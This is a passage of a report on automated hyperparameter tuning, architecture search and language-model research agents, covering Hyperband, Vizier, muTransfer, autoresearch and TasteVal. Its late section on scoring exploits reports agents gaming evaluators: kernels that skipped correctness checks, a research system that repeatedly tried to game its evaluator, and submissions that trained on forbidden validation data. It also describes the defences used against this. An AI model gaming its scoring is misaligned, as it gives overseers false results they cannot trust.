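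*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) runs several schedules, from aggressive to cautious, to avoid discarding good combinations that start slowly. In the paper's example, the five schedules start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 combinations, and the last trains all five to the end, which is ordinary random search. The schedule in the table is therefore only the most aggressive part of Hyperband, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out. In a test on handwritten digits, the second most aggressive schedule did best, which nobody could have known beforehand, and Hyperband did almost as well.

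Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search on three image datasets, and more than ten times faster than the standard Bayesian methods on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers, however, a Bayesian method with its own early stopping beat Hyperband, so Bayesian methods and early stopping work well together.

On one CIFAR-10 network, the best settings Hyperband found gave an error of 17.0%, compared with 18% for the best human expert's settings. A Bayesian tuner had reportedly reached 15.0% in 2012, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce this even after its inventors sent them the settings. Replacing the network reduced error more than tuning it did. Other networks already had much lower errors, mainly because they were more complex and people had found ways to enlarge the training data.

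### Vizier, a tuning service for a whole company

Google Vizier is the best-documented case of AutoML in daily use. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) described it as the company's de facto tuning engine, serving all of Alphabet, Google's parent. An engineer lists the settings to tune and their permitted ranges, and Vizier proposes combinations, records the scores and can stop weak trials. By default it used Bayesian optimisation for jobs with fewer than a thousand trials, though one research project on recurrent networks ran millions of trials.

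When Google tuned deep neural networks, early stopping produced equally good results with about half the computing time. Vizier can also learn from earlier jobs. In an experiment with a series of 30 jobs of only six trials each, the gap between the final results and the best possible was 37% of the gap left by random search. Learning from earlier jobs is useful for a production model that is expensive to train but that engineers retune year after year.

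Golovin and colleagues also tested the Hyperband researchers' claim that random search with twice the budget is about as good as Bayesian optimisation. On standard test functions, they found this was true only when there were many settings to tune, for example more than 16.

The service can tune anything that someone can score. Google's engineers used it to develop a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. The settings included butter, cayenne and baking time, and staff in the company's cafés scored the results. The cookies got much better. The dough stood for longer in large batches than in the first small ones, which unexpectedly made the cayenne versions spicier. A tuner can respond to such effects only if they change the score.

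Vizier has stayed in use. *Open Source Vizier* (Song, Perel and colleagues, 2022) reports thousands of users, and *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports millions of completed optimisations. Song's *Open Source Vizier* slides list Search, Ads and YouTube among the products Vizier has tuned, and architecture and algorithm searches among its other uses.

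Google says that Vizier has noticeably improved products used by more than a billion people, but it has not published how large the improvements were or how much time engineers saved. Steady use over many years is good evidence that engineers find the tool worthwhile, but we can't tell from it how much slower Google's research would have been without Vizier, because engineers would otherwise have tuned the same systems by hand or with simpler programs.

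### Tuning a model that can be trained only once

None of these methods works directly on the largest models. Developers of frontier models can typically afford only one training run at full size, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), so even 81 brief trials are too many. They can tune a small model instead, but they can't simply copy its settings because the best learning rate changes with size. In one small network, it changed about tenfold as the width (the number of units in each layer) rose from 256 to 8,192.

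*Tensor Programs V* (2022) explained why and offered a remedy called muTransfer. Each unit in a network adds up contributions from every unit in the layer before. At the start of training the weights are random, so the contributions largely cancel out. But a training step pushes many weights in a coordinated direction, so their combined effect grows with the number of units. The same learning rate therefore disturbs a wide network more than a narrow one.

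muTransfer addresses this by scaling the training settings with the model's width. With Adam, it divides the learning rate of the inner layers by their width and adjusts the starting weights and the output layer to match. A model 16 times wider gets an inner learning rate 16 times lower, while the main setting the user chooses stays the same. The user tunes a small model that uses this scaling and copies the settings to the large one.

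The paper's largest experiment used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. Its settings came from a random search on a model with 40 million weights. The search took 7% of the computation needed to train the large model once. The tuned model beat the published GPT-3 of the same size on most of the selected tests and was comparable overall to the published version twice its size.

This comparison exaggerates what tuning achieved. The new model represented word positions differently from the original GPT-3. The researchers retrained the original as a check, but mistakenly used its old method for representing positions, and noticed only after finishing all their experiments. They had also trained the new model at higher numerical precision to stop it from breaking down. They lacked the resources to retrain the original again, so part of the gain may come from these differences.

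A translation experiment in the same paper gives a clearer comparison. With enough computing for three full-size trials, random search reached 25.69 BLEU at best, and some of its runs failed. The same computing was enough for 64 trials on a model a quarter as wide. The settings found in those trials typically scored 26.34 on the full model, about level with the 26.40 of the standard settings, which people had worked out. MuTransfer made automatic tuning practical, but it did not beat careful human tuning on a familiar model.

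Another approach is to find the best settings for several small models, fit a formula and extrapolate. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models for this purpose, at a cost of nearly one million GPU-hours. That is about 42,000 GPU-days, almost twice the usual figure for Zoph and Le's architecture search, and on much faster processors. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), they recommend a learning rate of

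$$\eta = 1.79\, N^{-0.713} D^{\,0.307}.$$

A companion formula sets the batch size, the amount of text used in each step, from $D$ alone. On a model with 1 billion weights, the formulas came within 0.09% of the lowest loss found by an exhaustive search. Older rules from OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek gave losses just under 1% above it.

Such formulas are less universal than they look. According to this one, doubling the training text should raise the learning rate by 24%. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula of the same form in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, but in theirs doubling the text lowers the rate by 22%. Differences in training set-up may explain the contradiction. Li and colleagues let the batch size grow with the amount of text and reduced the learning rate during training, while Zhou and colleagues kept both constant after a short warm-up.

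Zhou and colleagues also compared their formula with an extended version of muTransfer on models with 4 and 12 billion weights, and the formula gave better results on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese. That comparison tested only one laboratory's version of muTransfer at two sizes. But muTransfer also showed limits in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), where it worked well for wider image networks and poorly for a much deeper one.

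In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple used an evolutionary search on a small model to find separate settings for different parts of the network. On a model with 50 million weights, ordinary tuning with one set of values for the whole network needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. When they transferred the settings to a run with about 600 times the computation, the advantage fell to 1.32 times. The optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested also lost much of their advantage at larger sizes, so gains on small models do not reliably predict gains on large ones.

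Even the smaller figure is in some doubt, because Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from separate learning rates. But they tried separate rates for only four parts of the network, while the Apple team distinguished 13 types and also tuned several other settings.

Developers still work this way. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a report on a new language model, describes choosing the learning rate and batch size from runs on models with about 5 and 10 billion weights. It reports that the best values depended strongly on which text was used to measure the loss. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a smaller project, fitted its formulas to models with 50 to 400 million weights and chose the trials with a grid. With only two settings to tune, a grid is a sensible choice, as Bergstra and Bengio acknowledged in 2012.

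The tuning itself has therefore changed little since 2012. Extending AutoML to large models required mostly human research. People worked out, from theory or from thousands of small runs, how the best settings change with size.

### Machine-found parts in current models

One way to judge the older searches is to check where each part of a modern language model came from. The 3,700 models that Li and colleagues trained follow a common recipe. They are Transformers that split text into tokens with a method that began as a data-compression algorithm in 1994, keep the numbers between layers in a steady range with RMSNorm, mostly mark word order with ALiBi, and are trained with AdamW. People designed all of these, and the only part with a search in its history is the activation function, SwiGLU.

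SwiGLU contains Swish, which Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google found in 2017. Their program combined simple mathematical operations into candidate functions, trained a small image network with each, and kept those that gave the best accuracy. The winner was

$$\text{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\beta x}},$$

a smooth version of ReLU. With $\beta = 1$, it is the same function as SiLU, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had described in 2016 and another group had proposed for reinforcement learning early in 2017. The search had rediscovered something that people already knew, although it also brought the function to wider attention by testing it on large image networks.

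Noam Shazeer, also at Google, built SwiGLU by hand in 2020. For an input $x$ and two weight matrices $W$ and $V$, it computes

$$\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies the two results number by number. The second factor acts as a gate that strengthens or weakens each number from the first, an idea that people had introduced several years earlier. In Shazeer's experiments, Swish without the gate was no improvement on ReLU. The gate did help, and it helped just as much with GELU, a function that people had designed, in place of Swish. If the 2017 search had never happened, today's language models would probably be about as good.

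Squared ReLU, from Google's Primer search, has a better claim to be a useful discovery. It sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest, and NVIDIA has since used it in its Nemotron language models. It was not entirely new either, because Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield had studied this family of functions in 2016. But the search showed it was useful in Transformers, where people had not been using it. Tests by Zhao and colleagues suggest the benefit is small.

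Architecture search has had its clearest practical success in image recognition on phones. Google's MobileNetV3 (2019) came partly from automatic search, and Google adapted it for the chip in its Pixel 4 phone. EfficientNet came from the same line of work. Phones suit the method because the networks are small enough to train many times, and because a program can measure accuracy and speed and balance the two. But people had designed the main building block of these networks for an earlier version, and they improved MobileNetV3 by hand after the search, for example by replacing the Swish activation function with an approximation that needs less computation.

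No search has yet produced a component comparable in importance to the hand-designed Transformer, which underlies nearly every large language model. Developers could replace Swish or squared ReLU with another function with little disruption, but removing the Transformer would require rebuilding the field's main systems.

Survival is an imperfect measure, however. Developers copy recipes that worked for others, so a part can spread through habit, and the leading companies no longer publish their full designs. Most human inventions disappear too, as Narang and colleagues found when they tested dozens of them. A fair comparison of people with programs would need to count the attempts on both sides, but researchers seldom publish failures. Survival also misses almost all tuning, because a learning rate remains only as a number in a configuration file, which doesn't show whether a person or a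 program chose it.

### Why many researchers still tune by hand

Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. Most of those who ran experiments had tuned their settings. The most common method was tuning by hand, followed by grid search. Few used anything as advanced as Bayesian optimisation, although it had matched experts at tuning eight years earlier.

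There was a good reason to tune by hand in 2011. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, which introduced two early automatic tuners that year, observed that people can be very efficient when they can run only a few trials. It predicted that the balance would shift toward automatic tuning as computer clusters made more trials possible. The following year, Bergstra and Bengio added that tuning by hand needs no special software and gives researchers some insight into how their system responds.

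That second benefit does not disappear with better tuners. In 2022, Niklas Hasebrook and colleagues interviewed practitioners about how they choose a tuning method. Their goals included understanding the model better, getting a good result and saving effort, and their choice also depended on the computing they had available. In 2021, Koen van der Blom and colleagues surveyed software teams and found that many had adopted AutoML only partly or not at all. Based on interviews, they suggested that this was because the tools were hard to use and needed extra computing.

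Automatic tuners can also be difficult to set up. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe sharp "cliffs" in their search, where a small change in a setting makes training break down. Random search wasted many trials, and standard Bayesian optimisation could also struggle. They instead used a method that moves in small steps from settings already known to work, roughly as a careful person would. But approximate tuning is often good enough. Li and colleagues at StepFun found a broad plateau around the best learning rate and batch size, where a small error has little effect.

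Language models may remove some of these obstacles, since they can read the code and decide what to tune. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the older methods on one small model and found that they were not yet better at the tuning itself.

The conference survey is several years old and describes people who publish papers, many of them at universities. It is weak evidence about engineers at a company with a service like Vizier. It also counts authors rather than training runs, and one project at Google ran millions of automatic trials, more than thousands of researchers could run by hand. So programs could be carrying out most tuning runs even if most researchers tune by hand.

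## Language-model agents on the same tasks

Unlike a classical tuner, a research agent can rewrite any part of the training program and run the result. In spring 2026, one such agent did about as well as the best classical tuner at improving one small language model. By October, the best agent matched human experts' results on a wider set of research tasks using less than half as much computing as they did. Nearly everything the agents produced still combined or adjusted techniques that people had published.

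### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, left a coding agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), the same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

Karpathy's system, autoresearch, has three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second holds the model, the optimiser and the training loop in about 630 lines of code, and the agent may edit any of them. The third contains a person's instructions in plain English. The agent thinks of a change, edits the code, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and checks the loss on validation text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds the next experiment on it. Otherwise, it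 discards the change. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

Most of the agent's findings were ordinary tuning. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List) describes a run of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 changes. The early ones included halving the batch size, lengthening the cooldown at the end of training, adding one layer and raising the learning rates for two parts of the network. All of the first eleven changed a number or a pattern already in the code. The smaller batch probably helped because it fits more training steps into five minutes, so it might not help in a longer run. Short trials caused the same problem in searches for optimisers.

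Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was just AutoML. Karpathy replied that the old architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because an agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. Autoresearch is an outer loop like any other AutoML system, but its search space is every program that will run, and its strategy draws on text the language model was trained on or has looked up.

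We can't tell whether this matters from the 11% speed-up or from the 19% gain that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, reported after 37 overnight experiments. A classical tuner with the same number of trials might have done as well.

### Nine methods on one small model

Ferreira and colleagues tested that possibility by comparing nine methods for improving Karpathy's model of about 50 million weights. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and three random seeds. To build a search space for the classical tuners, they used a program to extract every named setting from the training file. It found 14, including depth, batch size and several learning rates, and people then chose a permitted range for each.

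The four classical methods were random search, two Bayesian tuners (TPE and SMAC) and CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. Four other methods relied on a language model. One followed Karpathy in letting the model rewrite the whole training file, and another had it choose values for the 14 settings. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the predictor inside Bayesian optimisation. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model. The main experiment used Qwen3.5, an open language model with 27 billion weights, and Ferreira and colleagues repeated some tests with stronger models.

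The score is bits per byte, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts unseen text. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

| Method | What it could change | Best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur, with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
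| Code-editing agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole file | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, with Qwen | the whole file | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original version | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 14 settings | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Agent choosing settings, with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

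Within the fixed list of settings, the classical tuners won easily. The agent that chose settings barely improved on the starting point because it stayed so close to it. Its average step between trials was about a seventh the size of TPE's. LLAMBO, by contrast, tried very different combinations and ran out of memory about as often as random search did, even though its prompt listed every earlier crash. However, all the pure language-model methods in this part of the test used small or cheap models, and Ferreira and colleagues did not ask Opus 4.6 to choose the 14 settings by itself.

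Language-model agents did much better when they could edit the code. With Qwen, the code-editing agent beat random search, although the classical tuners reached a similar score about four times faster. With Opus 4.6, it finished 0.0002 behind TPE. That difference is too small to rank them with three seeds each, because scores varied between seeds by 0.0019 for TPE and 0.0027 for the agent. Ferreira and colleagues nonetheless conclude that code editing narrows the gap with classical tuners without closing it.

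A tie is still a poor result for the agent. It could change anything in the file, yet in 24 hours it did no better than a 2011 method that adjusted only 14 numbers. This may be because most of the available improvement lay in those numbers, in which case no system could have done much better than the older method on this task. The agent also lacked the internet access that Karpathy had emphasised. But the language models had one advantage, because the 24 hours did not include the time they spent thinking.

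The hybrid, Centaur, shows what a language model can add to a classical tuner, CMA-ES. CMA-ES keeps a best guess for every setting, a step size and a record of which settings to change together. In 30% of trials, Centaur passes all of this to the language model, which can keep the proposed combination but nearly always replaces it with its own. In one case CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched to an attention pattern that needs less compute. That trial set a new best score for the run.

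Centaur's scores also varied much less between seeds than those of CMA-ES alone (0.0005 against 0.0036). But giving the language model 80% of trials made the results worse, and with Qwen the score worsened to 0.9902, almost back to its starting value. A model with 0.8 billion weights, given only 10% of trials, reached 0.9744, nearly as good as Opus 4.6 with 30%. Much of the benefit on this task therefore seems to come from a little general knowledge about training, which even a very small language model contains.

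### Choosing among known parts

Agents may look more original on tasks where the choice of design matters more. In Li (2026), *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to build a system that recognises collisions in dashcam videos. They chose among six pre-trained networks for turning video frames into numbers (the backbone), five kinds of network for following those numbers through time (the encoder), four ways of combining the results, and various training settings. These choices give 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

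Li asked whether the agents were really searching for architectures or only tuning. The answer rests on a standard measure of how much of the variation in scores goes with the choice of architecture:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of experiment $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the overall average, and $\bar{y}_g$ is the average of the $n_g$ experiments that used architecture $g$. Li found that architecture explained 94% of the variance ($\eta^2=0.94$) and the other settings only 6%, and concluded from this that the agents had performed genuine architecture search.

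The figure reflects the list of options more than the agents. If one backbone on the list is far better than the rest, architecture will explain most of the variance no matter who chooses the configurations. In Li's follow-up on a second collection of dashcam videos, a random generator picked the configurations for all 31 experiments, and architecture still explained 75% of the variance.

The 94% fell to 50% when Li took ten experiments from each architecture, so that the popular ones no longer dominated. Among experiments with the best backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. Nearly all of the effect came from the decision to use V-JEPA 2, a network pre-trained on video, instead of networks pre-trained on still images. The agents spent about ten days on still-image networks before they tried it. A person who works with video would probably have tried it sooner.

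Li's comparison with random search is more relevant but not quite fair. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached an average precision of 0.985 (1 is perfect) and random search had reached 0.965. But Li started counting the agents' experiments only after people had fixed the last of several bugs, nearly three weeks into the project. By then the agents had settled on V-JEPA 2, while random search started with no information. Both figures also seem inconsistent with the best score Li reports for the whole project, which is lower, at 0.9245.

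Nobody had proposed the winning pair of backbone and encoder before. It is a discovery in the same sense as NASNet, which also combined published parts, so it is not evidence of an ability that AutoML lacked in 2017. The agents did go beyond the original search space once, by joining the outputs of three backbones. A classical tuner could not have done that, but the best version came tenth.

### Agents that rewrite a whole training recipe

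Ning, Li and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (May 2026). Each agent specialised in one part of a training program, such as the optimiser, the data or the architecture. It wrote down a hypothesis, edited the code and submitted it, and a separate program measured the result. The agents shared a log of each other's attempts and results. People set up the tasks but made no choices once a search had begun. In 1,197 trials on three tasks, the agents found 45 improvements.

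The gain depended heavily on how much work people had already put into the starting point. Parameter Golf is a public contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, using eight GPUs for ten minutes. The agents started from a record entry and reduced its loss by 0.81% in 900 trials. For NanoChat, a small language model, Ning and colleagues started the agents from the standard public recipe, and the agents raised the score on a set of language tests by 38.7% in 200 trials. The third task was to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible. The agents cut the time by 4.59%, partly by skipping accuracy checks used only for logging.

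On NanoChat, one agent noticed that some layers were using a slow version of attention and moved all twelve to a faster one. The other agents saw in the log that there was now time to spare and used it to train on more text. That produced the largest single jump, more than half of the total gain. The agents eventually raised the target for the amount of text more than tenfold, which suggests that the original recipe had left part of the permitted time unused. A good engineer would have found the same improvement, but a classical tuner would have found it only if somebody had already listed the type of attention as an option.

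The shared log mattered more than the number of agents. In matched runs of 200 trials on Parameter Golf, specialists found 16 improvements with the log and 3 without it. Without the log, they submitted programs that exceeded the time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19% with it. Ten identical agents with the log found 10 improvements, and a single agent found 14. None of these controls is a classical tuner or a random search, so the study cannot show how much of the 0.81% needed a language model.

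Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their agents combined and repaired known techniques, and that none of the trials produced anything as new as the Transformer.

### AlphaEvolve, ASI-Arch and AIDE²

Agents have also worked on software that large companies use. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind used it to improve a rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications on its chips. The new rule made an important kernel (a small program that runs one operation on a chip) 23% faster, which reduced the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%.

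The two percentages show how little of the training process the improvement touched. If the kernel takes up a share $p$ of training time, making it 23% faster saves

$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)\approx 0.19\,p,$$

so a saving of 1% means that $p$ is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5%. Gemini models had helped to speed up the training of Gemini, which is literally AI improving AI, but the gain was too small to make much difference to the next round. As Ning and colleagues point out, AlphaEvolve was aimed at algorithms and infrastructure, not at complete training recipes. Its gain also had a clear measure that no one seriously disputes, and it was in use at one of the largest AI developers.

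ASI-Arch had a much worse reception. In July 2025 a team of Chinese researchers described it as an "AlphaGo moment" for architecture design. Its agents ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 designs that the team called state of the art. All were variants of linear attention, a form of the Transformer's main operation that needs less compute. Other researchers objected that the models were very small, that the margins over human designs were narrow and that the team's claims went far beyond these results.

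A large search makes narrow margins especially doubtful. If all 1,773 designs were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still be expected to score about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. The team retrained promising designs at a larger size, which removes some of this luck. But the 106 designs still need an independent test, like the one Narang and colleagues ran on Transformer changes, before they count as advances.

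In AIDE², agents improve other agents. Weco AI, a small company, had already built AIDE, an agent that treats machine-learning engineering as a search through a tree of candidate programs. AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes AIDE² as an outer loop that rewrites AIDE. Weco published the results on 14 July 2026. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), eight days of automatic rewriting produced a better agent than the company's experts had built in two years, and Weco called this the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement.

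By a stricter definition, AIDE² is not self-improvement. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) distinguishes systems in which one agent improves a separate agent from those in which an agent edits its own code. If the improved inner agent never takes over the outer loop, the same improver produces every round of improvements, so AIDE² is a powerful tuner for research agents. The obvious experiment is to put the rewritten agent in charge of the outer loop and see whether it finds improvements faster than the original did.

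### TasteVal: agents against human experts

Those studies measure skill at choosing experiments and skill at writing code together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The system under test, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but cannot write or run the code. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, does that and reports back. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one GPU.

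They also recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budget but no AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt on each task became the standard for comparison. This standard is demanding, but it reflects the best of the few experts who attempted each task, not the best of all 24.

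The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{GPU-hours the model needed to reach score } s}$$

Here $s$ is the final score of whichever side did worse. If an expert takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passes after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding it for everyone hardly changes the multiplier. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by a human expert cost $9,123. The trend is clearer than the exact level. Among the best models at each date, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three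 months after that.

The models' final scores, however, did not speed up in the same way. Their gain over a weak starting solution, relative to the experts, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The newer models reach a human level of performance much sooner but do not go much further beyond it. For research, halving the computing needed for a known kind of result is useful in a different way from producing a result that people could not have reached.

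Jaffe and Sherburn looked for such results directly. They had Claude Fable 5.0 sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts in a new way, and "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part. To count as "invented", a submission needed a structural part that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 had one, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including experiments the models had abandoned.

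The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. This changes how to interpret Li's question about known parts, since choosing and combining them is most of what skilled researchers do when they have 40 GPU-hours and a score to improve. The test can show that agents now do this kind of work as well as people. It provides little evidence about whether agents could invent something like attention, because the experts had no time to do so themselves.

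Agents have moved along this scale. Ning and colleagues cite MLGym, a 2025 benchmark in which the gains often came from better hyperparameters rather than new methods. The older models in TasteVal behaved the same way. OpenAI's o1, for example, usually swept the settings of its first working solution. Most runs with a multiplier above 0.5 had composed submissions, and modified ones were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol. Describing agents as expensive hyperparameter tuners was therefore roughly right in 2025 but is now out of date.

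The March 2026 conclusion about code editing is probably out of date too. The strongest agent in that comparison used Opus 4.6. On four TasteVal tasks, its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a multiplier of 0.14, while Opus 5.0 had 1.12. Since Opus 4.6 had already matched TPE, a current model would probably beat TPE. This cannot be confirmed from TasteVal, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models only with experts and a deliberately weak solution, not with a classical tuner. How well TPE would do on their tasks in 40 GPU-hours is unknown.

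Two further experiments suggest why agents need fewer trials. In one, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results so far. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. Bayesian optimisation also predicts the outcomes of untested trials, but only from the results of its own search. In the other experiment, Opus 5.0 used computing more efficiently when it spent more time thinking. A version that had to keep thinking while each experiment ran was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard version and cost 53% more in total, though with so few tasks the efficiency gain could be due to chance.

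Agents were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The same carelessness about random variation undermined many claims in architecture search, and an agent running hundreds of trials has many more chances to mistake that variation for an improvement.

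The tasks also gave every participant a clear score to aim for, which researchers seldom have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had known the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how well the model would compare with experts who didn't know it either.

TasteVal also doesn't cover the choice of what to work on. Anthropic tested part of this in August 2026 with its TASTE benchmark, in which a model identifies which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is only about two standard errors better than guessing.

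*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what people published in 2026. The agents picked similar broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests score agents on their agreement with human researchers, so an agent with better ideas than the researchers would also score badly. The results are good evidence that models do not yet share researchers' judgement, but weaker evidence that the models' judgement is bad.

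### When agents exploit the scoring

Weak baselines inflated many results in architecture search, but scoring errors are the more serious danger with research agents. Any search for the highest score favours candidates that the scoring program overrates, just as shared weights overrated some architectures in ENAS. An agent that writes its own code has many more ways to exploit a mistake in that program than a tuner that can change only 14 numbers.

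In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write GPU kernels, had made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside users found that one of the supposedly fast kernels was about three times slower than the standard version. Some of the system's kernels had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana acknowledged the problem and withdrew the speed-up claims. The measurement was wrong even though the baseline was reasonable, so a better baseline would not have caught the problem.

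Scoring can also go wrong without any exploit. In the dashcam project, the program loaded the wrong split of the data and scored 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set. Two other bugs made it ignore settings that the agents had chosen, including the loss function. Li estimates that such silent errors affected about 8,975 of the 10,469 experiments. When a program crashed, the agents' first attempt at a repair succeeded in 52 of 64 cases, but people had to find the bugs that produced no error message. As people fixed four bugs, the best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245.

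The problem persists in more capable systems. Clauday's newsletter *Loop Daily* (2026) reported that an automated research system from the company Recursive set records on three benchmarks in June 2026. Recursive admitted that the system kept trying to game its evaluator, and that strengthening the evaluator became part of the work. The newsletter is weak evidence for the records, but the admission is more credible because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing detail about its own product.

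The usual defence against cheating is to keep the scoring out of the agent's reach. Ning and colleagues timed their image classifier from outside the program that the agents could edit, so an agent could not just print a faster time. In TasteVal, the Researcher saw scores on one set of data, but the result came from a second, hidden set. An AI auditor then read the full record of every run, and people checked whatever it flagged. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on the validation data, which the rules forbade. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the newest models, although Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rates partly to prompts and tasks they designed to discourage cheating.

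A fixed evaluator may become too weak as the agents it judges improve. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluator can change too. The system replaces its evaluator only when a new one does better on a set of trusted examples. The researchers call the work preliminary and want to test it on longer searches. People still have to supply the trusted examples, and an error in them would carry over into every evaluator the system accepts.

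## Measurements of the overall pace of progress

If automation speeds up AI research, the field as a whole should improve faster. Measurements of overall progress show no visible speed-up during the years when AutoML spread, although they are too rough to rule out a modest one. In November 2026, outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and they tentatively attributed most of the speed-up to AI. In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in its own research.

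### Algorithmic progress through the AutoML years

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, algorithms have become twice as efficient. Multiplying a model's training compute by this gain gives its effective compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects the best-known estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited a 2020 paper from an earlier team at OpenAI that put the efficiency gain at 1.68 times a year, and guessed in 2025 that it had risen to about 4 times. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year for the cost of running models rather than training them.

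Amodei's two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that progress accelerated. A gain of 1.68 times a year halves the required computation every 16 months, and a gain of 4 times a year halves it every six. The first figure comes from the 2020 paper, which was about image networks and left out gains from better use of hardware. The paper's last data point, from 2019, was EfficientNet, which came partly from an architecture search. The paper covered only a handful of networks, too few to tell whether such searches sped up progress.

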